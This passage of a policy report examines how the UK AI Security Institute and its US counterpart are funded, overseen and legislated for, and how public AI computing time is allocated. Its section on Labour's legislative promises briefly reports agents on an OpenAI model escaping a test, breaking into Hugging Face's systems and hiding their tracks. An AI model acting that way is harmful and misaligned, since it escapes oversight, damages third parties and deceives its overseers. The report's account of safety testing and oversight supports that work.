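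A ministry also has access to secret intelligence. To judge whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which steps real attackers fail at, and governments do not publish that information. The head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, joined the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. An outside body could get security clearance for its staff, but intelligence agencies would probably share less with it, and more slowly.

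AISI's leaders have been unusually close to prime ministers. Henry de Zoete, now one of its two directors, advised Sunak on AI. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. Matt Clifford combined similar roles at ARIA, but Leung's combination was more awkward because AISI's findings can embarrass companies a growth adviser wants to attract. She is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

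### A new remit by announcement

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, he explained the change to parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He said the institute focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not "centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He also gave it a new team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office.

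Kyle said this better described priorities the team had "always focussed on", but that was only partly true. When Sunak launched the institute, the government said it would examine every kind of risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to people losing control of AI altogether. Kyle kept loss of control as a concern, and warned parliament that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He left bias to other parts of his department.

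He had reasonable grounds for a narrower remit. AISI had few experts, and studying bias in hiring software, for example, takes different skills from testing a model's knowledge of viruses. The Haldane principle also leaves such broad choices to ministers. Many observers also linked the new name to Washington. Three days before the announcement, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

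The new remit seems to have had a modest effect on AISI's research. The institute has since published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots change people's minds, a topic that goes beyond a narrow definition of security. But staff who disagreed with the new remit had no statute to cite, and Parliament had no vote on it. A later minister could remove loss of control from the remit in the same way.

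### The move to the Cabinet Office

When Andy Burnham's government abolished the science department (DSIT) in July 2026, it moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use more AI (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). UKRI and ARIA went to the enlarged business ministry. At the end of November, AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

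The Cabinet Office is close to the prime minister and to the officials who coordinate national security, so AISI's warnings should reach them quickly. But it also now wants civil servants to adopt AI, while employing the people who test whether AI is safe. The Atomic Energy Commission had a much stronger form of this conflict because it both licensed reactors and paid to develop them. AISI does not license anything, and its results matter to the Cabinet Office partly because the government is buying the technology. Still, a finding that a popular model is easy to hijack would be inconvenient for a department that had just given it to thousands of staff.

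The move also complicated scrutiny, because the Commons committee that has examined AISI most closely this autumn officially shadows the business ministry, to which AISI does not belong. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported in September that ministers admitted parts of the old department had still not been reassigned.

### Labour's promises of legislation

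In this debate, "statutory footing" can mean either a law that makes AI companies submit to testing or a law that establishes AISI itself and protects it from ministers. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised only the first, "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July made a similar commitment.

In November 2024, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that legislation the following year would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. No such bill appeared in 2025. Press reports said ministers were delaying it partly to align with the Trump administration.

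By October 2026 the government had still not introduced a law on the most powerful AI models, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of parliament (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not done so. The case for legislation had become more urgent that summer, when agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took steps to hide what they had done.

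Ministers gave different signals about AI regulation in the autumn. In a September letter to a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) committed only to keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. In October, the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

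The clause would partly fulfil Labour's first promise. It would do nothing to fulfil the second, because the new powers would belong to the government. AISI still has no statutory basis two years after Kyle's speech, and under the clause it would remain a unit that ministers can rename or move.

### Grants and company money

AISI also funds researchers outside government. In October 2024, it launched the Systemic Safety Grants with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council to support research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, banks, power networks and other systems that society relies on. The government put £8.5 million into the programme. The first phase offered £4 million in grants of up to £200,000, enough for about 20 projects.

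The Alignment Project is larger and has many more funders. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, including when the systems have more information than the people supervising them. The government launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, UKRI, ARIA, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. Teams could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million. Amazon also offered computing credits worth up to £5 million.

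In February 2026, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million and Microsoft joined, bringing the total to £27 million. At the same time, AISI announced the first 60 grants, to teams in eight countries.

AISI selects the projects, with outside experts to review proposals and an advisory board. But AISI is legally part of its department, so its grants are the minister's grants. The Haldane duty covers UKRI's money but not grants that a ministry awards itself. A minister could therefore strike a project off AISI's list without the kind of veto power that Australia abolished. Nobody appears to have accused a minister of doing so, and the sums are probably too small to attract much attention. A larger programme might be more exposed to such interference.

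Company money is less worrying in alignment research than it would be in testing, because the companies want somebody to solve alignment. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product. OpenAI's pledge was about a fifth of the total, so the project could survive if OpenAI left, whereas the Health Effects Institute (HEI) would be in serious trouble if either of its main sponsors did. But a company may still prefer research that improves its own methods to research showing that those methods cannot work. The choice of advisers matters for the same reason. The computer scientist Zico Kolter, whom the government named as an adviser at the launch, also sat on the board of OpenAI, which became a funder seven months later.

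HEI deals with this by having independent committees choose the studies and by publishing a report on every one. The Alignment Project could do the equivalent by publishing a rule that funders take no part in selection, listing reviewers' interests, and requiring the release of negative results.

The harder problem is that AISI tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while raising research money from both companies and relying on them for early access to new models. An AISI official who wants to publish a harsh result knows that the company could withdraw from all these arrangements at once. AISI can be blunter about open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot take them back. It has reported, for example, that the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyberattack skills.

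### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

A third party can also interrupt AISI's access to models. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies." The American government has its own centre for testing advanced AI.

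Relations were already less smooth than they looked. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on governments to slow the pace of AI development. A company can sincerely want more government oversight and still withhold a model from a particular government.

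On 11 October, 17 days after that first report, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called this a softer stance on international safety work. AISI had no legal means of insisting on early access, and regained it because the administration changed its mind.

A British law giving AISI a right of access would have had limited effect. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a company whose British duty conflicted with a White House request might launch its model in Britain later, or not at all. Parliament can regulate a company's British offices and its business with British customers, but not its laboratories in San Francisco. Britain's main leverage is access to its market, which a government would hesitate to restrict because doing so would deny British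 businesses the best models.

Under the law, a company could still have told an administration that asked it to stop sharing models that it had no choice, instead of having to justify sharing them voluntarily. The two governments would then have had to settle the matter between themselves. The law would also have covered Anthropic's earlier decision, if the White House had no part in it.

Being inside government probably did not hurt AISI during those 17 days. An independent body that lost its access would have had to ask ministers to raise the matter with Washington, and ministers might have dealt with trade and defence first.

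### The Commons committee's report

Five weeks after access returned, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a law to secure it. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and credits its work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. The committee wants to protect both but thinks goodwill is no longer enough, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that any action will follow when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

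The committee lists ten gaps in British law. Those closest to AISI's present work are no legal power to access models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and weak controls on models that companies use internally before release. AISI can ask to see a model, but it cannot find out what a company is doing with a model the company has not mentioned.

Closing other gaps would require a body with the power to give orders. Companies do not have to report serious incidents or produce evidence of safety before a release, and nobody can make them halt a dangerous deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards before a company publishes a model's weights, because the company cannot recall them afterwards. Defining unacceptable harm, settling liability when AI injures someone, and protecting whistleblowers are matters for parliament and the courts.

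The committee wants a statutory right of access and a regulator separate from AISI. It also insists that government, "accountable to Parliament", must decide which risks society should accept. On this view AISI would supply evidence, a regulator would enforce the rules, and ministers would defend the rules in public. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had already reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In September it asked for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

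A select committee heard from AISI on 13 October for its report *Guardrails for growth*. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence first, followed by representatives of four AI companies, and then AISI alongside senior government officials. Under long-standing government guidance, civil servants who appear before select committees speak for their ministers. AISI's staff could therefore describe their findings but, unlike the former employees, were not free to criticise the government's policy.

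### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The next day Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs and published it.

The passages he read are in a transcript that Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, put online (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They believed, also with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

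Burnham responded with four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. People should keep control of AI at every level. Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. The last was to get the most benefit from AI while limiting the danger, partly by keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

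An outside body would find it hard to match this influence. AISI's warning reached the prime minister on a Sunday and became part of his policy on Monday. But Burnham wanted to publish the letter. He had said in September that AI would top his G20 agenda, and he had been talking to the companies, some of which had also told him that intervention was needed. The warning supported his plans, so it was easy to release. This case doesn't show what would happen to a letter in which AISI warned that a model the civil service used every day was unsafe, or that the government's own AI strategy was adding to the danger.

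Byrne raised a related problem in the same session, telling Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If AISI's experts worked inside the companies, as Burnham's third principle suggests, AISI would need to settle in advance who could remove material from their reports, and to stop the experts from becoming too friendly with their hosts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission always has inspectors stationed at reactors, but moves each one on after at most seven years.

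### Inside government, at arm's length, or a regulator

AISI's record so far is a decent argument for keeping it inside a ministry. It has survived a change of governing party and a later change of prime minister, it has recruited well, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. No minister is known to have suppressed one of its findings. Unlike ARIA, it is also subject to the Freedom of Information Act because it is part of a ministry, although officials can refuse requests for policy advice or security material.

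The weakness of that argument is that AISI has mostly agreed with ministers about what matters. A finding that a minister disliked would test its independence, but outsiders might never hear of one. If a government lost interest in AI safety, it could cut AISI's budget, move its staff to another team and call this a reorganisation, without a vote in parliament and perhaps without a debate.

A statute could prevent most of this without cutting AISI off from government. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts, is a useful precedent. It depends on the Treasury for money and works with Treasury officials every day, but the 2011 Act that governs it gives it "complete discretion" in how it does its job and a legal right to the government information it needs. A similar Act could let AISI publish without a minister's clearance, with a narrow exception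 for security, and allow its directors to be dismissed only for stated causes.

Setting up a new body would take parliamentary time and could distract scarce staff for a year or more. Pay would need fresh approval from the Treasury, and intelligence agencies would have to decide what to share with the new body. The Cabinet Office could reduce the disruption by keeping AISI's staff as civil servants, as many people who work for independent public bodies already are.

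An independent AISI would still have had to wait those 17 days in September and October, because independence from British ministers would not give it a right of access to American models. A right of access, in turn, would not have stopped Kyle from changing the remit. Parliament would have to legislate for both independence and access, but could do so in separate bills. Access is probably more urgent, because AISI can do its job reasonably well under a friendly minister but cannot test a model it does not have.

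Making AISI the regulator would combine legal powers with staff who already understand the models. Britain has so few such people that splitting them between two organisations could leave both short. A regulator without its own experts might have to trust the companies' figures.

The committee's preference for separation is still the better one, mainly because companies would be less open with AISI if it were a regulator. They tell its researchers about half-finished models and awkward failures partly because AISI cannot fine them. If it could, their lawyers would want to approve every conversation. A regulator that had tested a model and let it go on sale would also have a reason to defend its tests when something went wrong. And ministers would put far more pressure on it than they ever have on a research unit.

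Like the American nuclear regulator, a British AI regulator could have a small technical staff and the right to commission studies from another public body, in this case AISI. The regulator would demand the model, and AISI would test it and publish its findings whether or not the regulator acted on them.

### Whether AISI should fund research

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, argue that AISI should avoid "becoming a research funder" because its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset, should spend their time on work that nobody else can do. They propose that AISI support Britain's AI testing industry, for example by developing Inspect, its free software for running tests, and by helping to set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. They also propose that it plan research with ARIA on neglected subjects, such as ways to verify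 what AI agents have done.

AISI already funds research, so in practice the argument is about how large that role should become. At £27 million, the Alignment Project is less than 2% of the roughly £1.6 billion that UKRI plans to spend on AI over four years. AISI probably needs only a few people's time to run it at that size, and learns a lot about who is doing good work. At ten times the size, the project would need proper panels, appeals and auditors, and would take up much of the attention that managers should be giving to the next model.

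Conflict of interest is a better objection to AISI's grant-making than staff time. AISI needs outside researchers to tell it when its tests are wrong, and people who hope for its next grant may be reluctant to do that in public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's alternative, in which AISI would spend its time helping British testing firms to grow, also creates a conflict. It would give AISI an interest in the firms' success, which might make it slower to admit that one of them had missed something dangerous.

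Moving the grants to UKRI or ARIA would let AISI's researchers advise on priorities without deciding who gets the money. At UKRI, the grants would also come under the Haldane duty, which does not cover them at AISI. But either body would soon need reviewers who understand alignment, and many of the best-qualified people in Britain work for AISI or for the companies it tests.

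## The US centre for testing advanced AI

The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Like AISI, it tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, cannot give them orders and has no basis in statute. In 2026 the White House removed its director after four days, and officials later told the centre to stop publishing its reports on models.

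### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the unit in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. Leading companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop noted that Congress had never formally authorised the institute, so Lutnick did not need a vote. He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to be the industry's main point of contact in government.

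A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan gave the centre the further job of testing Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and publishing the results "as appropriate". The centre's stated purpose had moved from making AI safe towards helping American companies and exposing the faults of their Chinese rivals. Its daily work seems to have changed less. Two people familiar with the centre told the news site Transformer that it was still testing the most advanced models, as it had under Biden.

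The centre took its present name in autumn 2026. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Despite the new name, the centre has not narrowed its work to machines more intelligent than people.

### Two directors in four months

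In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, as its director. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The administration did not publicly cite his ties to Anthropic as a reason, though an official might reasonably worry about a tester's ties to a company whose models he will judge.

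Chris Fall took over but resigned in July, after three months. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August citing reports that the White House had pushed Fall out too. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director. He was still doing both jobs in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

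### How the reports stopped

In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that shifted much of the work to national security agencies. It asked developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). It also told the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

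A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). A short pause was defensible, because details of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker, and agencies setting up a classified process might want to settle what they could safely make public. But the White House finished its framework for testing models in August, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre had still not resumed publishing its research.

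The framework itself is also secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them under freedom of information law.

In July, the centre and AISI released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it attempting cyberattacks. A joint report may be harder to suppress, since the foreign partner could publish the findings anyway. Khanna complained that the centre no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration had asked it to study in the Action Plan.

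Some Republicans objected too. In June Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked two White House officials to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He agreed that the NSA's expertise was vital, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

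### Money and influence

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. It says AISI's funding is almost six times that amount. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

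The safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found but none that the American centre found, according to Transformer. Some of the centre's findings may be secret, so this comparison probably understates its work.

The centre also had little influence on the government's biggest decision about a model that summer, the Commerce Department's export controls on Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between senior officials, business leaders and a former White House adviser, in which the test results mattered little.

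### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that under this arrangement politics will influence judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. No one appears to have shown that it has altered any findings, but the June pause had already silenced the centre. Some in the industry support stronger testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, though it could want better tests without wanting the results made public.

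Other people think that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because its distance from him did not help it in the dispute over Mythos and Fable. AISI's closeness to the British prime minister probably helped its November letter shape his policy, though the letter also suited his plans. The American centre, however, would send its findings to a White House that had stopped it from publishing.

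The extra prominence may also go to other bodies. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). He has also asked his science advisers, rather than the centre, for a report on AI's risks. In September he asked leading companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but his administration has not said how it will check that they comply. A centre that tested their models and published the results could do much of that checking.

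Distance from the White House did not protect the centre either. In April and June it formally answered only to NIST and the Commerce Department, yet the White House removed its director and officials stopped its reports. The new arrangement may therefore add little to the president's power over the centre, and mainly makes that power harder to see, because an informal request may leave no document for Congress or a court to examine.

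### The House bill

On 18 June, nine days after the news of the publication pause, Obernolte, Foushee and colleagues (2026) introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* in the House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte is a Republican from California and Valerie Foushee is a Democrat from North Carolina. The bill would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it within NIST. The House science committee approved the bill a week later by 29 votes to 0.

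The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the centre three broad activities. It would measure AI's risks, including those to national and economic security; help companies and government agencies exchange information about those risks; and support American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation. These aims can conflict. A report that a leading American model is easy to misuse would serve the first aim but might undermine the third by hurting the company that developed the model.

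The text does not contain the word "safety", and most of the dangers it lists come from people attacking or misusing AI systems. The House Science Committee broadened its scope slightly by adding research on explaining how models reach their answers, standards for AI agents, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research on their own. Some researchers fear that such systems are one of the main ways people could lose control of AI.

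Testing would stay voluntary. Companies could sign agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations, but the director could not make rules or enforce them. No government in the United States could regulate a company's activity using information the company had given the centre about it.

Obernolte published a more ambitious draft on 2 June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors whom AI companies would have to hire. But it would also override many state AI laws for three years, and Transformer reported that opposition from Democrats had left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Obernolte then tried to pass parts of it separately.

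The narrower bill has also moved slowly. In August the bill-tracking site Modern Action still listed the committee's vote as the latest step. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Which problems the bill would have prevented

Burns could have been dismissed just as easily under the bill. It requires the commerce secretary to appoint a director with suitable experience, which Burns had, but gives the director no fixed term or protection from removal, and the Senate no vote on the appointment. Congress may be able to protect the head of a body that only tests and reports, despite the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential dismissals, but this would be harder for a unit inside a government department. A less contentious rule would require the secretary to send Congress written reasons for any dismissal. Khanna was still asking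 for reasons nearly four months after Burns left.

The bill sets a three-month deadline for appointing the first director but none for replacing one who leaves. It therefore would not have filled the vacancy after Fall resigned.

The bill would have done a little more about the missing reports. It says the director "may" publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", which would at least make clear who decides. But a director whom the secretary can dismiss at any time would probably obey a White House instruction not to publish. Congress could instead require the centre to publish every evaluation, as the Health Effects Institute does with its studies. Where details were classified, the centre would withhold them and publish a short summary.

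The bill would also require a company's consent before the centre could release information the company had provided. This is reasonable for trade secrets, and without it companies might share less. But the text does not make clear whether the rule covers results the centre gets by testing a model the company has lent it. If it does, an American company could block an unflattering report, while the developer of a Chinese open-weight model could not. The public could then learn more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of the American models most people use.

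The bill would not have stopped the Commerce Department from deleting the details of its testing agreements, because it does not require anyone to publish them.

The bill would formalise the centre's link with the White House. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the president's science office, and would have to be included whenever the White House brought agencies together on AI policy. The secretary would report to two committees of Congress each year, including on the centre's consultations with other agencies. These provisions would probably have given the centre a better hearing over Mythos and Fable, though a right to attend meetings does little when officials settle a matter by lobbying the president privately. The bill would not forbid informal requests to the centre's staff.

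The law would prevent a president from abolishing the centre without Congress. But it would expire after five years, so a later Congress could end this protection by doing nothing. Transformer judged in July that the administration had sidelined the centre but was not threatening to close it, so the protection would not have helped much in 2026.

The bill would change the centre's funding most, authorising $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice the present budget but only about a quarter of AISI's. An authorisation sets a limit, and Congress decides separately each year how much to provide. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Transformer's sources attributed the $20 million figure to a procedural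 rule that caps new funding in such bills at that amount. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, said the centre should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

The bill would also let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift that cap too. Fifteen such experts would make a real difference to a unit this small, though frontier AI companies could still pay them far more.

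## Who allocates public computing power for AI research

The testing centres in London and Washington and the researchers whom public bodies fund can all be short of machines, even when the centres can hire experts. A safety team might want to train a hundred versions of a model, each with a slightly different safeguard, to see which ones fail. That takes thousands of hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Few universities can afford enough of them, so governments buy or borrow machines and share out the time. A body that does this is called a compute steward. Its decisions resemble grant decisions, but ministers can interfere with them more easily.

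### How machine time differs from money

A research council that finds no good project in March can usually spend the money in June, but GPU hours left idle in March are lost. A body that allocates computing time therefore has to keep its machines full, which favours teams that can start at once over teams whose better idea needs another six months. Winners of the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), a competition for time on Britain's public machines, cannot significantly delay their start and must work within usage quotas.

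Supply is also fixed in the short run. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public AI machine, has 5,448 GPUs, according to the UK government. Running them all year without a fault would supply about 47.7 million GPU hours. Ministers cannot increase that total partway through the year, as they can with a grant budget. Unless the steward rents extra capacity from a cloud company, it can give one team more time only by taking it from others.

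A steward can also change its priorities suddenly. The business ministry and UKRI reserve the right to pause any project in the open call to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", though they promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. Some emergencies do need a quick response. In March 2020 American laboratories and companies pooled supercomputer time for research on COVID-19, and few people would have wanted them to wait for a committee. But the ministry and UKRI do not define an urgent requirement in their guidance or promise to disclose pauses. Cancelling a grant usually produces a letter that a court can examine, as researchers found when they sued NSF, whereas moving a project down a queue might leave no record except missing results.

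The hardware ages quickly too. ARCHER2, a general science supercomputer in Edinburgh, opened in 2021, and the UK government's (2025) response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* extended its life only to November 2026. A steward with machines like this has to ask ministers for new ones about twice a decade. ARIA's ten years of protection from closure would do little for a steward whose only computer was obsolete after five.

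### Britain's AI Research Resource

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, form the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Dawn, the smaller of the two, has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. The first phase cost £300 million, and the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) reports a £1 billion commitment to expand capacity twentyfold in five years.

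UKRI runs the competition for use of the UK's public AI computers, and a joint team from UKRI and the business ministry makes the final decision on each project. The government pays for the machines and universities run them. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) also names HPE, Nvidia, Intel and Dell as hardware partners, but the open call's rules give them no say over who uses the machines. The rules do not mention a governing board.

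The Haldane duty probably does not cover officials' decisions about who gets time on public computers, because it applies when a minister gives UKRI grants or directions. In January 2025 the government agreed to appoint "AIRR programme directors" with significant autonomy, much like ARIA's, but the 2026 call still left the final decisions to officials.

Ministers also influence the choice through the subjects of the calls, as they do with themed programmes at the research councils. AI safety was not among the open call's six priority areas, which were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology.

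Companies can get time on the machines through the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million government fund that buys shares in British AI start-ups. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, successful portfolio companies receive up to 1 million GPU hours each. The maximum award is an eighth of the total shared by all the winners of the open call, which was about 8 million hours.

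Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* reserves this route to computing power for a small number of "strategically significant" companies. It lists four criteria: relevance to British capability, a plan for growth, technical quality and a real need for computing power. "Trust & assurance" is one of the fund's focus areas, so a start-up that sells safety tests has a clearer path to a supercomputer than an academic studying whether such tests work.

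The fund has a sensible purpose, since a start-up that cannot get chips in Britain may move abroad. But it gives the government a financial interest in who gets computing time. A study that exposed a serious flaw in a portfolio company's model could reduce the value of the government's shares, and the researchers might be running that study on a machine the government controls. Nobody appears to have accused officials of favouring companies in which the government has invested, but publishing the hours each company receives would make this easier to check.

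### From application to machine time

Suppose a university lecturer wants to know whether researchers can detect a model's hidden bad habit by examining its internal activity. She plans to train many models with such habits and needs 600,000 GPU hours, enough to keep nearly 70 chips running all year. The open call accepts requests for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours.

One of the four scored criteria combines fit with the priority areas and credible results, so the applicant's first problem is showing that her subject fits. Her best chance is to present the work as a new algorithm or software tool, which counts as AI for scientific discovery. She must also show that the project is ambitious, that she has used GPUs before and needs more of them, and that she has considered the ethics.

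Researchers apply by 17 July 2026, and UKRI checks that they are eligible. Each applicant then reviews up to five other applicants' proposals, and UKRI rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the review deadline. This system, called distributed peer review, addresses the shortage of reviewers by making every applicant a reviewer. UKRI divides applicants into pools so that the scores they give cannot affect their own ranking.

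The assessment puts each proposal in one of three tiers. Suppose a pool has 4 million hours of computing time and the top tier takes 3 million. If ten middle-tier proposals together ask for 5 million, UKRI can draw among them at random until the remaining million is allocated, so perhaps two of the ten will be drawn. The joint team then makes the final decision. Successful applicants get an offer letter, fill in an equality form and receive a link to the machine.

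The earliest start date was 24 August, less than six weeks after the deadline. That is quick compared with the months that applicants for Australia's Linkage Projects waited for a result. The partial lottery also makes favouritism less useful.

The lecturer's fellow applicants review the proposal, and most of them probably work on proteins, materials or fusion, because the call asked for those subjects. They have few reasons to favour a friend in AI safety, but they may be unable to tell a good safety proposal from a fashionable one. Danielle Li's study of American medical grants found a similar trade-off between bias and expertise.

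An award of computing time does not include money, so a lecturer needs a grant from another funder to pay her staff. The project can fail if either funder refuses, or if the computing time runs out before the grant arrives. A business has to cover part of its project's cost itself. For experimental development, the award can cover at most 45% of a small firm's project costs.

### EuroHPC's board and its votes

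A single minister would find it much harder to redirect the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body that owns its supercomputers outright or jointly with participating countries or, in some cases, companies. Its founding regulation, published on EUR-Lex, gives it its own legal personality and establishes it until the end of 2033. It has about €7 billion for 2021–2027. The EU pays about €3 billion, the participating countries match that, and private members add €900 million, according to the European Processor Initiative, a European chip-design project.

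EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* lists one representative of the European Commission and representatives of 39 countries, including Britain and Canada. The EU holds half the votes. On decisions about buying machines, the countries that pay share the other half in proportion to their contributions, so neither the Commission nor any single country can win a vote alone.

Companies have no seats on the Governing Board, but they sit on a separate advisory board that it appoints. The industry association ETP4HPC joined as a private member in 2021 and described its role as advisory. This arrangement gives companies less power than HEI gives carmakers, who must approve its directors.

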